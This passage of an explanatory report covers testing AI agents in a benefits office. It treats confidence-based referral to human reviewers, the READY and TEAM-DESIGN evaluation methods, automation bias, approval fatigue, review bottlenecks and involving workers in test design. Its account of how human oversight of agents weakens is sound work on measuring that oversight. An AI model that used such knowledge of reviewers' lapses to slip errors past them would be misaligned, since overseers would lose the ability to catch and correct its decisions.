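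### Officers alone, agent alone, or both

To judge the joint arrangement, the office needs results for officers alone, the agent alone and both together, on the same kind of cases. Comparing the joint arrangement only with officers alone shows whether the agent improves on the present service, but not whether the officers' checking adds anything to what the agent would achieve unaided.

Suppose the agent states how confident it is in each decision. The office accepts the agent's decision without review in the 70% of cases where its confidence is highest. It refers the other 30% to an officer, who sees the agent's decision and can change it.

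| Arrangement | Accepted cases (70%) | Referred cases (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 92.6% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent alone | 94% | 70% | 86.8% |
| Both, with strong reviewers | 94% | 92% | 93.4% |
| Both, with weak reviewers | 94% | 80% | 89.8% |

The joint arrangement is more accurate than either the officers or the agent alone when the reviewers are strong, but the same agent with weak reviewers is no better than the old process.

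The difference lies mostly in how many of the agent's errors the reviewers catch. The agent is right in 70% of the referred cases. If reviewers leave 97% of those correct decisions alone and correct 80% of the wrong ones, they finish with about 92% right:

0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 0.92

If officers correct only 40% of the agent's wrong proposals, they decide about 80% of the referred cases correctly, compared with 84% when they work unaided, so seeing the proposals has made them less accurate. The office could hide the proposals and have officers decide these cases from scratch, which would bring overall accuracy to 91%.

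### Choosing which cases a person reviews

The office chose to accept 70% of cases, but another share might have worked better. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing the share and then testing that choice. The procedure, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), comes from Scale AI and has four steps.

1. The tester runs the agent on every test case without human help and saves its result, its stated confidence and whether the result met the success criterion.
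2. On half of the cases, the tester tries out oversight policies, such as "review everything below 80% confidence", and picks the cheapest one that reaches the required accuracy.
3. The tester freezes that policy.
4. The tester applies it to the other half of the cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval for its accuracy reaches the target.

The second step is quick because officers review the work only after the agent has finished. Changing the threshold doesn't change what the agent did, so the tester can reuse the saved results. If officers instead approve steps while the agent works, their decisions affect what it does next, and the tester has to run or simulate every policy separately. The tester holds back half of the cases for the same reason that the people who write the agent's instructions see only some of them. If the frozen policy fails, the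 tester can't adjust it and try again on the same cases.

For review at the end of a case, accuracy is

*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *a*ₕ

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. With strong reviewers, the invented office gets 0.70 × 0.94 + 0.30 × 0.92 = 93.4%. Setting *R* to the officers' present 90% shows that reviewers have to get about 81% of the referred cases right for the office to break even.

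The average cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. If the agent costs $2 per case and a referred case takes 15 minutes of an officer's time at $60 an hour, the average is $6.50. An officer working alone costs an average of $13 per case.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on medical audits. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, using half to choose each policy and half to test it. The target was 76%.

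Without help, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the first 375 cases right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%, a difference of one case. But the qualifying policy for GPT-5.4 sent 39.2% of cases to a person, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% of the time for GPT-5.4. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50%.

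Another system, GLM-5.2, needed review in only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but did not qualify because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold separated its cases finely enough, and it met the target only when a person reviewed every case.

However, comparing systems at a single target can mislead. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. The nearest threshold available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. An office should therefore compare review needs across a range of targets before choosing a supplier.

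### Assumed reviewers and measured ones

No clinician reviewed a case in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right, regardless of the agent or the difficulty of the case. They also calculated the minimum reviewer accuracy each policy would need to qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna would therefore not have qualified if reviewers had been slightly less accurate than assumed.

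The assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate limits what the study can establish. The agents were less accurate than that on the cases they handled alone, so sending more cases to reviewers always raised overall accuracy, up to 90% when a person reviewed everything. An agent in this study could therefore save clinicians' time but could not improve on clinicians who checked every case. Agents also saved little time when the target was high. With a target of 85%, every system needed review in more than 90% of cases, partly because Chatrath and colleagues chose each policy to exceed its target by five points on the first half of the cases. For the 85% target, that meant reaching the 90% ceiling.

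A benefits office can measure *a*ₕ directly by having officers review referred cases under ordinary conditions, with the agent's proposal on the screen, and comparing their decisions with reference answers. If they get 92% of 300 cases right, the figure is accurate to within about three points, which adds about one point of uncertainty to the overall accuracy. The officers' accuracy on their usual work is a poor substitute, because referred cases are harder than average and the officers reviewing them start from the agent's proposal.

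Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use expert judgements to decide which answers can be released without review. One model proposes an answer and another scores it. Experts then mark a sample of the answers that would go out unreviewed, and the method approves a release rule only if there is strong evidence that its error rate is below the organisation's limit. In a case study on questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgements accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

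In READY's terms, Cho and Sun measure *a*, the accuracy of unreviewed work. They don't measure *a*ₕ, because they take the expert's judgement as the standard of quality. The invented benefits office would fail their test with a 5% limit even if its reviewers were excellent, because 6% of its accepted cases are wrong.

### Does the joint arrangement beat both alternatives?

READY tests whether people and an agent working together reach a target. They might reach it and still be less accurate than the agent alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an organisation should keep a joint arrangement only if it beats both people alone and the agent alone.

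An office running the joint arrangement sees only the joint result. To find out what an officer would have decided alone, it has to give the case to another officer who hasn't seen the agent's proposal. Khosravi and Huo call this a replay, and their method, TEAM-DESIGN, selects which cases to replay when the budget doesn't cover them all.

The office first runs all three arrangements on a small pilot set. From this it learns how well it can predict a missing result from what it already knows about a case, and how close each of the two comparisons is. Every later case then has some chance of a replay by an officer alone and a separate chance of a replay by the agent alone. In simplified form,

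chance of replay ∝ √(*s* / *k*) / *d*

where *s* is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, *k* is the cost of the replay, and *d* is the estimated distance between the joint arrangement's advantage and the advantage that the office requires. A further weight moves the budget towards the comparison that needs more evidence. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely.

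For example, the office can predict fairly reliably what an officer would do with a simple rent increase, so it replays few of those cases and more of the ones involving shared households. It has to correct for this when it calculates the averages. If a case had a 20% chance of being replayed, the difference between its predicted and actual result counts five times, to make up for similar cases that nobody replayed.

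In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, TEAM-DESIGN recognised a superior joint arrangement 77% of the time, against 65% for a standard method that doesn't account for how close each comparison is. When the two were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN's rate was 39%, against 44% for the standard method. The benefits office is likely to gain from dividing its budget unequally. Because it can save the agent's proposal before the officer sees it, it gets the agent-alone result at almost no cost and can spend the whole budget on officers.

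Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed two published studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support. They scored 8,723 judgements across six settings by how close the stated probability was to the true diagnosis. In all six settings, clinicians with AI support scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. Comparing them only with unaided clinicians would not have shown that the AI scored higher by itself. In two settings, the gain over unaided clinicians was small enough to be chance. The six settings are not independent confirmations, because they come from only two studies, and neither study followed real patient care.

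People and an agent can also do better together than either does alone. On a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, which Khosravi and Huo cite, an agent alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

### What earlier experiments found

The clinical result is consistent with earlier experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, expressing differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be combined. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where participants chose between fixed options. Tasks such as writing showed a gain, but it could be due to chance.

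The outcome depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. Two of the three tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues cite from one study show the contrast. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

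Another, simpler reason follows from the formula for the net effect of an automatic check. Suppose officers review every case, correct 40% of the agent's errors and spoil 3% of its correct decisions. If the agent is right 85% of the time, the review adds 6 percentage points of accuracy and takes away about 2.6. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the same review adds 2 points and takes away about 2.9, so the office would be more accurate without it. A review process that passed its test with one agent can therefore fail with a more accurate one.

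Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and uses 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied widely between experiments.

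In the newer data, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the benefits office, the agent would calculate the amount and the officer would phone the landlord instead of rechecking the calculation. The finding is only a correlation, and the 2024 review had found just three experiments that divided the work this way.

An office may have good reasons to keep reviewers who don't improve average accuracy. The law may require a person to decide, or the reviewers may introduce small mistakes but stop the rare decision that would wrongly end a claim. The office should then measure how often they stop such decisions.

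### When reviewers follow the agent

Reviewers often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they could have found the right one, which researchers call automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect without removing it. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

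People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. The reviewers' accuracy depends on the agent they review, so an office can't measure *a*ₕ once and reuse it for every later version. The recruiters' result suggests that a better agent could make its reviewers less accurate.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with time, because extended use of AI weakens the abilities a reviewer needs. An agent produces more steps and text than anyone can read and repeatedly asks for approval. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers have been found to take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Reviewers also get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues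 take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that an operator is less prepared to step in the more a system does by itself.

Their paper is a position paper that reviews other people's research, much of it on older automation, chatbots and programming. It doesn't measure how fast reviewers of an office agent lose their skill, and some of its evidence on AI agents comes from users' own reports. The mechanism is plausible enough to test for, but a test before launch can only record how good the reviewers are at the start, so the office would have to measure them again months later.

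The office can at least make the first measurement realistic. Officers who know that a third of the proposals in a test are wrong will look harder than officers who meet one error in 30 cases. But a realistic error rate makes the test long. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, accurate to within about ten percentage points, the office needs about 100 errors, which means 3,000 reviews at one error in 30. As a compromise, the office can plant a few known errors among cases that look live over several weeks, and check that nobody sends out the planted decisions.

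The office can also measure how much the agent's proposal influences people by giving half of the officers a case with the proposal and half the same case without it. If the officers who saw a wrong proposal make the same error far more often than those who didn't, the proposal is the likely cause. Mitchell and colleagues recommend design changes to counter this influence, including deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of reviewers, and regular practice at the underlying work. One such pause would be to have officers record their own answer before they see the agent's. This takes nearly as long as deciding the case alone, so the office would probably reserve it for decisions such as ending a claim.

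### Work that moves elsewhere

Even if reviewers stay attentive, there may be too few of them. The best evidence of the effects of such a shortage comes from software development, where agents are used most.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

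The company coped mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without a comment stayed at about 50%.

Developers reversed no more of their changes than before, and the changes needed no more fixes afterwards. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because people reverse only the faults they notice. A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The data come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI use is a factor of about 1.5, compared with a doubling in the raw figures.

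Other projects show signs of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI software, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and that human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. Automated review may not solve the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers and a set of interviews gave no support to the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. The interviews suggest that developers may be trying AI review because the number of pull requests is growing.

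*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code developers produced with AI tools became finished software. The study compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more bundles of code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied.

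Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more output from the earlier stage is a poor replacement for human effort at the next. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, and both inputs starting at 1, the model for one stage is

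output = (½ · *x*⁻³ + ½ · *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the amount of incoming work and *h* is the human effort. If *x* triples and *h* stays the same, output rises by 24%. If *x* grows without limit, output still rises by only 26%.

These estimates may not carry over to other work, and they leave out software that companies build for internal use. The study also has no direct measure of quality, so some of the new apps may be poor. But the same limit exists wherever people have to finish what an agent starts. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) expect human judgement and realistic evaluation to become the main bottlenecks in software as writing code becomes cheap.

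The benefits office can calculate the most cases its officers could handle with the agent. They now spend 13 minutes on each of 80 cases a day, or about 1,040 minutes. With the agent, 30% of cases need a 15-minute review, which averages 4.5 minutes per incoming case. The same officers could therefore handle at most about 230 cases a day, however fast the agent works. That would be enough to clear the backlog of 800 in just over a week.

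Now suppose the agent's letters are correct but hard to follow, and one claimant in ten phones for a 20-minute explanation. The average rises to 6.5 minutes and the limit falls to 160 cases a day. If a separate call centre takes those calls, the officers' time log won't include them, so the test has to count the call centre's minutes as well.

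## What operational workers add to the design of the test

The call centre staff could have told the benefits office before any test began that claimants phone about letters they can't follow. The engineers who built the agent would probably have found this out much later. Schmitz and colleagues advise public bodies to design evaluations with operational workers, and the best reason to do so is that workers have this kind of knowledge. The argument assumes that a fair comparison requires knowing how the work is actually done, that much of this knowledge is unwritten, and that the people who do the work have it. Any of these claims could be wrong. Even if they are all right, the test's designers still have to get the knowledge from the workers and use it in the test.

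### Eye screening in Thailand

Google developed a system that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In the laboratory it was more than 90% accurate. It could return a result within ten minutes, whereas patients in Thailand waited up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics while a parallel study measured the system's accuracy there.

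The nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them as too unclear to judge, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of one morning.

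Suppose a system rejects 21% of photographs and reads 90% of the rest correctly. Only 71% of patients then leave with a correct result. Using the 90% laboratory figure in a comparison would be unfair to the existing process.

The developers may not have needed the nurses to find this out, since they could have learned the rejection rate by running the system on a few hundred photographs from the clinics. But they could not have learned from photographs that a rejection might make a patient travel and miss a day's work, sometimes when the nurse believed there was no sign of disease. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the rules of the accuracy study after the visits. An eye specialist reviewed each rejected photograph with the patient's records, and the team no longer referred all these patients automatically.

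The nurses didn't know everything the test required either. Most felt able to tell whether disease was present but not how severe it was. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." People can use this kind of knowledge when they see a case but can't put it in a manual, and a questionnaire would miss it. Similarly, an officer in the benefits office knows how claimants write but may never learn what happens to them after the letter goes out.

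No second team built a test without visiting the clinics, so nobody can say how much such a team would have missed. Finding the problems also didn't solve them. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, noted two years later that slow connections and trouble with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

### Cases and exceptions

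Most of the benefits office's test cases come from the archive, which contains only what somebody recorded. Officers can add cases it may have missed, such as a landlord who writes on a tenant's behalf or a claimant who sends the same message three times. The observer who records how the officers work can also note how each request arrives and then check whether it appears in the archive. To find exceptions, the observer can ask each officer to open her last ten cases that took more than half an hour and explain what made them slow. This is likely to bring up more than asking in general what is difficult.

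*Nurturing Capabilities* (Khullar, Nalin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose developers worked with staff in this way for nine months. The non-profit Noora Health employs nurses in India who answer health questions on WhatsApp. About 10,000 messages arrived each day, and roughly 80% were greetings, thanks, spam and the like. The developers had a language model sort the messages so the nurses would see only the medical ones.

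Some of the model's mistakes depended on context. It filtered out a bare "yes" or "no", even when it answered a nurse's question. It also repeatedly misclassified dates. The developers themselves had decided to treat voice messages and pictures as non-medical, and then realised that most were medical.

At the start, nurses wrote the model's examples, with about one nurse and 114 examples for each of the six languages, but these cases still got through. Later the developers displayed the model's label beside each message, without hiding any messages, and asked the nurses to mark any wrong labels. People evidently don't think of every exception when they write examples from memory, so the benefits office should also have its officers correct real output from the agent. However, Khullar and colleagues found some of the errors by reading chat logs themselves, so we can't tell from the study how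 many they would have missed without the nurses.

### A message about a child

In this invented case, a claimant writes on 10 March that her son has gone to stay at his father's. Under the office's manual, officers recalculate the payment when a child leaves the household. The tester therefore requires a cut from 710 to 620 a month, with notice in time, as for the claimant whose son moved out.

A case officer reads the draft test and objects. In her experience, this wording usually means a stay of a few weeks, and she would phone to ask when the boy is coming back. She adds that removing a child from the claim also cancels his free school meals, which the school takes a month to restore.

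The office checks what she says before it changes anything. Its lawyer confirms that the benefit rule disregards absences of up to eight weeks. In 29 of the 40 similar cases in the archive, the child was back within eight weeks. To pass, an agent must now leave the claim unchanged and ask the claimant when the child will return. An agent that cuts the payment at once fails, no matter how good its letter is.

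The office's test has 600 cases, and 30 of them are of this type.

| | Agent correct | Officers correct |
|---|---|---|
| The other 570 cases | 525 | 514 |
| The 30 cases, first criterion | 27 | 4 |
| The 30 cases, revised criterion | 6 | 26 |
| All 600, first criterion | 552 (92%) | 518 (86.3%) |
| All 600, revised criterion | 531 (88.5%) | 540 (90%) |

The agent is 5.7 points ahead under the first criterion because officers lose points for asking a sensible question. Under the revised criterion, it is 1.5 points behind. The rule about short absences was already in writing, but the officer contributed the knowledge that messages like this one usually fall under it.

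### What a costly error is

A small difference in error rates can matter a lot to someone who knows what the errors are. The nurses' system missed about 1% of medical messages. Khullar and colleagues put this at 100 messages a day, which the organisation found unacceptable, so it had people check every message that the model had judged non-medical. The figure of 100 seems to come from applying the 1% to all 10,000 daily messages. By the researchers' own definition, the rate covers only medical messages, of which there were about 2,000 a day, so the system probably missed nearer 20.

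During the project the developers switched to a cheaper model. The average miss rate rose from 0.60% to 0.83%, and the cost fell from $10 to $5 a day. With 2,000 medical messages a day, the switch saves roughly a dollar for each additional missed message, with about five more misses a day before the human check. A nurse who has read such messages is better placed than an engineer to judge whether the saving is worth the extra misses, because an engineer might regard two models with error rates below 1% as equivalent.

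The benefits office can get similar judgements by showing each officer 20 pairs of errors, such as a wrong reference number in a letter and a payment that starts a month late. The officer says which error is worse and how long each takes to correct. The office can use the answers to help set severity weights and decide which errors should fail a case outright.

Workers also know what an existing measure leaves out. Noora Health counted the tickets its nurses created, one for each medical query. A nurse told the researchers that 100 tickets might represent 250 families, because she also followed up on earlier conversations and updated records. She said it would be unfair to judge her work by tickets alone. A benefits office that compares its agent with its officers by cases closed per day would make the same mistake.

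The nurses also missed the thank-you messages that the filter removed, which had given them a sense that their work mattered. This problem would not have shown up in any accuracy score, because the filter had correctly labelled the messages non-medical. The developers later created a separate category for these messages and resumed sending them to the nurses.

### Grading together

People often work out what they want from an answer only when they start to grade answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed this among nine developers using a tool for building automatic checks. A language model had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets, and the developers graded samples of its output. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of error and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any answer containing something other than a proper noun,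 but later wanted to accept answers made up mostly of proper nouns. The study calls such changes *criteria drift*.

All nine were software developers and had at most 40 minutes to use the tool, so the result may not carry over exactly to case officers. But it fits the experience of teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they mark.

Drift is awkward for an office that has to fix its success criterion in advance. The office can let the criterion change while officers grade practice cases, then freeze it before the final test. It should also check whether the changes make the criterion stricter or looser. The two developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule did so to fit what the model produced, and officers who see only the agent's letters may lower their standard in the same way.

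It helps to ask people for criteria before showing them the agent's work. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had three groups write criteria for judging answers to requests about diet or algebra: ten experts, ten people who had used such services, and five language models. Each group worked from the request alone, then revised its criteria after reading three answers. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians drew on their training to set exact limits, such as less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar in a cereal. The models mostly rephrased the request. After reading the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features already in those answers. The second round was still useful because experts reacted to errors and service users reacted to gaps.

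The benefits office could combine these findings in one procedure.

1. Officers read claimants' messages without seeing any decision, and write down what a right outcome requires.
2. Two officers separately grade 60 finished cases, half from the agent and half from colleagues, in random order and without names.
3. They meet to discuss only the cases on which they disagree, and record the reason for each disagreement.
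4. The office rewrites the unclear criteria, asks its lawyer to check them, and freezes them.
5. The same officers grade 60 new cases with the frozen criteria.

Suppose the two officers disagree on 15 of the first 60 cases, and nine of those disagreements are about whether a letter may quote the benefit rule instead of explaining the cut in plain words. The office settles that question, and the officers disagree on only six of the next 60. The discussion has made the criterion clearer, and those six cases may be hard to judge even with the clearer criterion.

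For each letter, the officers should say where it falls short instead of giving a mark out of ten. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that language models used as judges also work best, in this person's experience, when they give examples of strengths and weaknesses.

Records of past discussions can supply test criteria without taking up more of the officers' time. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design software, starts from recorded discussions in which experts criticised a proposal. Language models turn the record into yes-or-no criteria, and researchers make the final decision on each. If the experts raised a flaw but never agreed on a remedy, the agent has to identify the flaw but doesn't have to fix it. The benefits office could use appeal files and team leaders' notes in the same way. If officers never settled whether a partner who stays four nights a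 week belongs to the household, the agent should notice the question and pass the case on.

### When to hand a case to a person

Officers can also suggest which kinds of cases the agent should leave to them. The office can test each suggestion by checking whether the agent makes more errors in those cases than in others. The next table does this using the 69 cases in the invented test that the agent got wrong under the revised criterion.

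| Condition the officers suggested | Cases | Agent wrong when it applies | Agent wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child is away and no return date is given | 30 | 24 (80%) | 45 of 570 (8%) |
| Income from self-employment | 60 | 15 (25%) | 54 of 540 (10%) |
| The message is longer than a page | 72 | 8 (11%) | 61 of 528 (12%) |

Message length doesn't help, although officers may well find long messages tiring. The condition about children is worth adopting. If officers handle those 30 cases and get 26 right, the score for all 600 rises from 88.5% to 91.8%. As with the shared tenancies, the office would have to confirm the gain on new cases. The office could also try instructing the agent to ask for the return date itself.

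Research on child protection gives reasons to trust workers' judgement about when to step in and reasons to check it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of possible child maltreatment, and hotline workers decide whether to investigate. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2022 study by Cheng and others found that the program's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its wrong decisions.

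*Better Together?* (2025), however, reports a field experiment in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial differences in who was investigated among low-risk children. The experimenters suggest that the score may have changed stereotypes that workers relied on when they had no other benchmark. A handover rule proposed by experienced staff may therefore still be unfair, so an office should compare each rule's results between groups of claimants, as it does for the agent's own decisions.

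### Does involvement make the test better?

None of these studies built two tests of the same system, one with workers and one without, and checked which better predicted errors in service. An experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?* comes closest. It compared two programs for checking product descriptions, one that chose its own criteria and one that used criteria a person had approved. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, but the program with human-approved criteria caught 73% of the bad ones, compared with 49% for the other. On a second task, using transcripts of doctor-patient calls, both programs caught 33% of the bad outputs.

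The gain on the first task is large, but the researchers supplied the criteria themselves, and two of them also graded the outputs. The two programs selected their checks by different methods, which may account for part of the gain.

Involving experts can also change very little. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks spent with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers first wrote evaluation criteria from guides they found online, but considered the result too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with paid teaching consultants, who made only minor edits. The consultants could not see how a change in wording affected the automatic judge's scores, and some had trouble remembering to assess the criteria rather than the chatbot.

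One developer guessed that expert input could raise the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but nobody measured this. The workshops might have achieved more if the consultants had received the criteria beforehand and been able to test each change immediately, as some of them suggested.

There is even less evidence for agents. The Thai system read photographs, the Indian one sorted messages, and the university team built a chatbot, so none of them had to update a record and then write a letter about it. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where more than 40 experts discussed agents specifically. They recommended working closely with domain experts and with those who deploy and operate the systems, but this is professional opinion.

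In the meantime, the benefits office can record whether each case or criterion an officer suggests exposes an error that the existing test missed. If 50 suggestions expose none, the officers' time is probably better spent elsewhere.

### Fear, habit and lack of time

Officers who expect the agent to replace them have a reason to make it fail. They might propose unusually hard cases, grade its letters harshly or withhold useful knowledge. One of the teaching consultants described giving "all my tips and tricks" to a program that collected sample conversations, even though the developers were trying to take the consultant's job.

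The office can limit the effect on the score. It should keep the cases officers suggest in a separate set and measure overall accuracy on a random sample from the archive. Blind grading makes it harder to mark the agent severely. Neither measure will persuade officers to share what they know, so the office also needs to make a credible commitment about jobs. The consultants took part largely because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Managers who have already paid for an agent have the opposite interest, so they shouldn't control the test either.

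Officers may also defend a habit because it is familiar, even one as faulty as Michigan's averaging of wages. The office in the example therefore asked its lawyer and searched the archive before accepting the officer's point about the child. If the lawyer had found no rule about short absences, the office would have kept the first criterion and learned that its officers were making a mistake.

Lack of time is another obstacle. The German officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that staff outside digital units often have very heavy workloads and see additional duties, including developing evaluation metrics, as a burden. The officials worked in AI-related roles, so this is their impression of other staff.

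If six officers each spend ten hours on the test, the benefits office pays $3,600 for their time, and without replacements its backlog grows by about 280 cases. The office should therefore arrange cover and keep the sessions short. The teaching consultants found grading whole conversations so tedious that the developers took over, believing they now had a reasonable sense of how the consultants would apply the criteria.

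That decision also shows how experts can lose influence after they have been consulted. The developers later dropped criteria on which most scores were perfect, because these didn't help them tell two models apart. Dropping them makes sense for comparing models, but not for deciding whether to launch an agent. An agent that always sends the legally required notice gets a perfect score on that criterion, and the office still needs to know if a later version stops sending it.

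Many workers are never consulted. For *AI and Job Quality*, Bell (2022) collected diaries and interviews from call-centre agents in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States. Bell concludes that workers rarely directly influence the creation of workplace AI or decisions about its use, and recommends treating them as subject-matter experts throughout. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found that only one of the child protection studies it reviewed had asked workers about their concerns and needs.

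The interviews by Schmitz and colleagues suggest involving officers early instead of asking them to approve a finished test. Officials described relations between project teams and the units that approve their work as adversarial, and some teams scaled back their plans before those units had seen them. Officials who had worked in mixed groups reported more successful projects. The benefits office could put two officers in the group that designs the test, and reply to them in writing whenever it rejects one of their criteria. Schmitz and colleagues caution that a technology may influence the judgement of workers who help oversee it, so some central oversight should remain.

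### Other workers and claimants

Two officers can't speak for everyone whose work the agent changes. In the Indian project, the share of messages assigned to the nurses fell from about 60% to 40%. Messages the model judged non-medical went to two colleagues who had previously trained patients by phone. They soon called their messages "uncountable", and one worried about taking leave because the work would fall on the other. The organisation added three more people. A test designed only with the nurses would have made the new system look like a reduction in work. The benefits office has the same reason to include someone from the call centre when designing its test.

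Claimants' interests differ from those of all the staff. In the study of diet and algebra answers, people who had used such services cared more than the experts about plain language, layout and cost. A benefits officer might insist that a letter cite the correct paragraph of the rule, while the claimant wants to read in the first line what she will receive and when. Officers also benefit from fewer appeals, and a letter can reduce appeals by making the right to appeal hard to find.

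The office can ask a few claimants, and a welfare adviser who represents others, to write their own criteria before they see the agent's letters. They should do this separately from the officers, since people who depend on the office for their rent may not want to contradict its staff. If their criteria conflict with the officers', the head of the office has to decide between them and give her reasons, because averaging the scores would hide the conflict.

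### Duties to inform and consult

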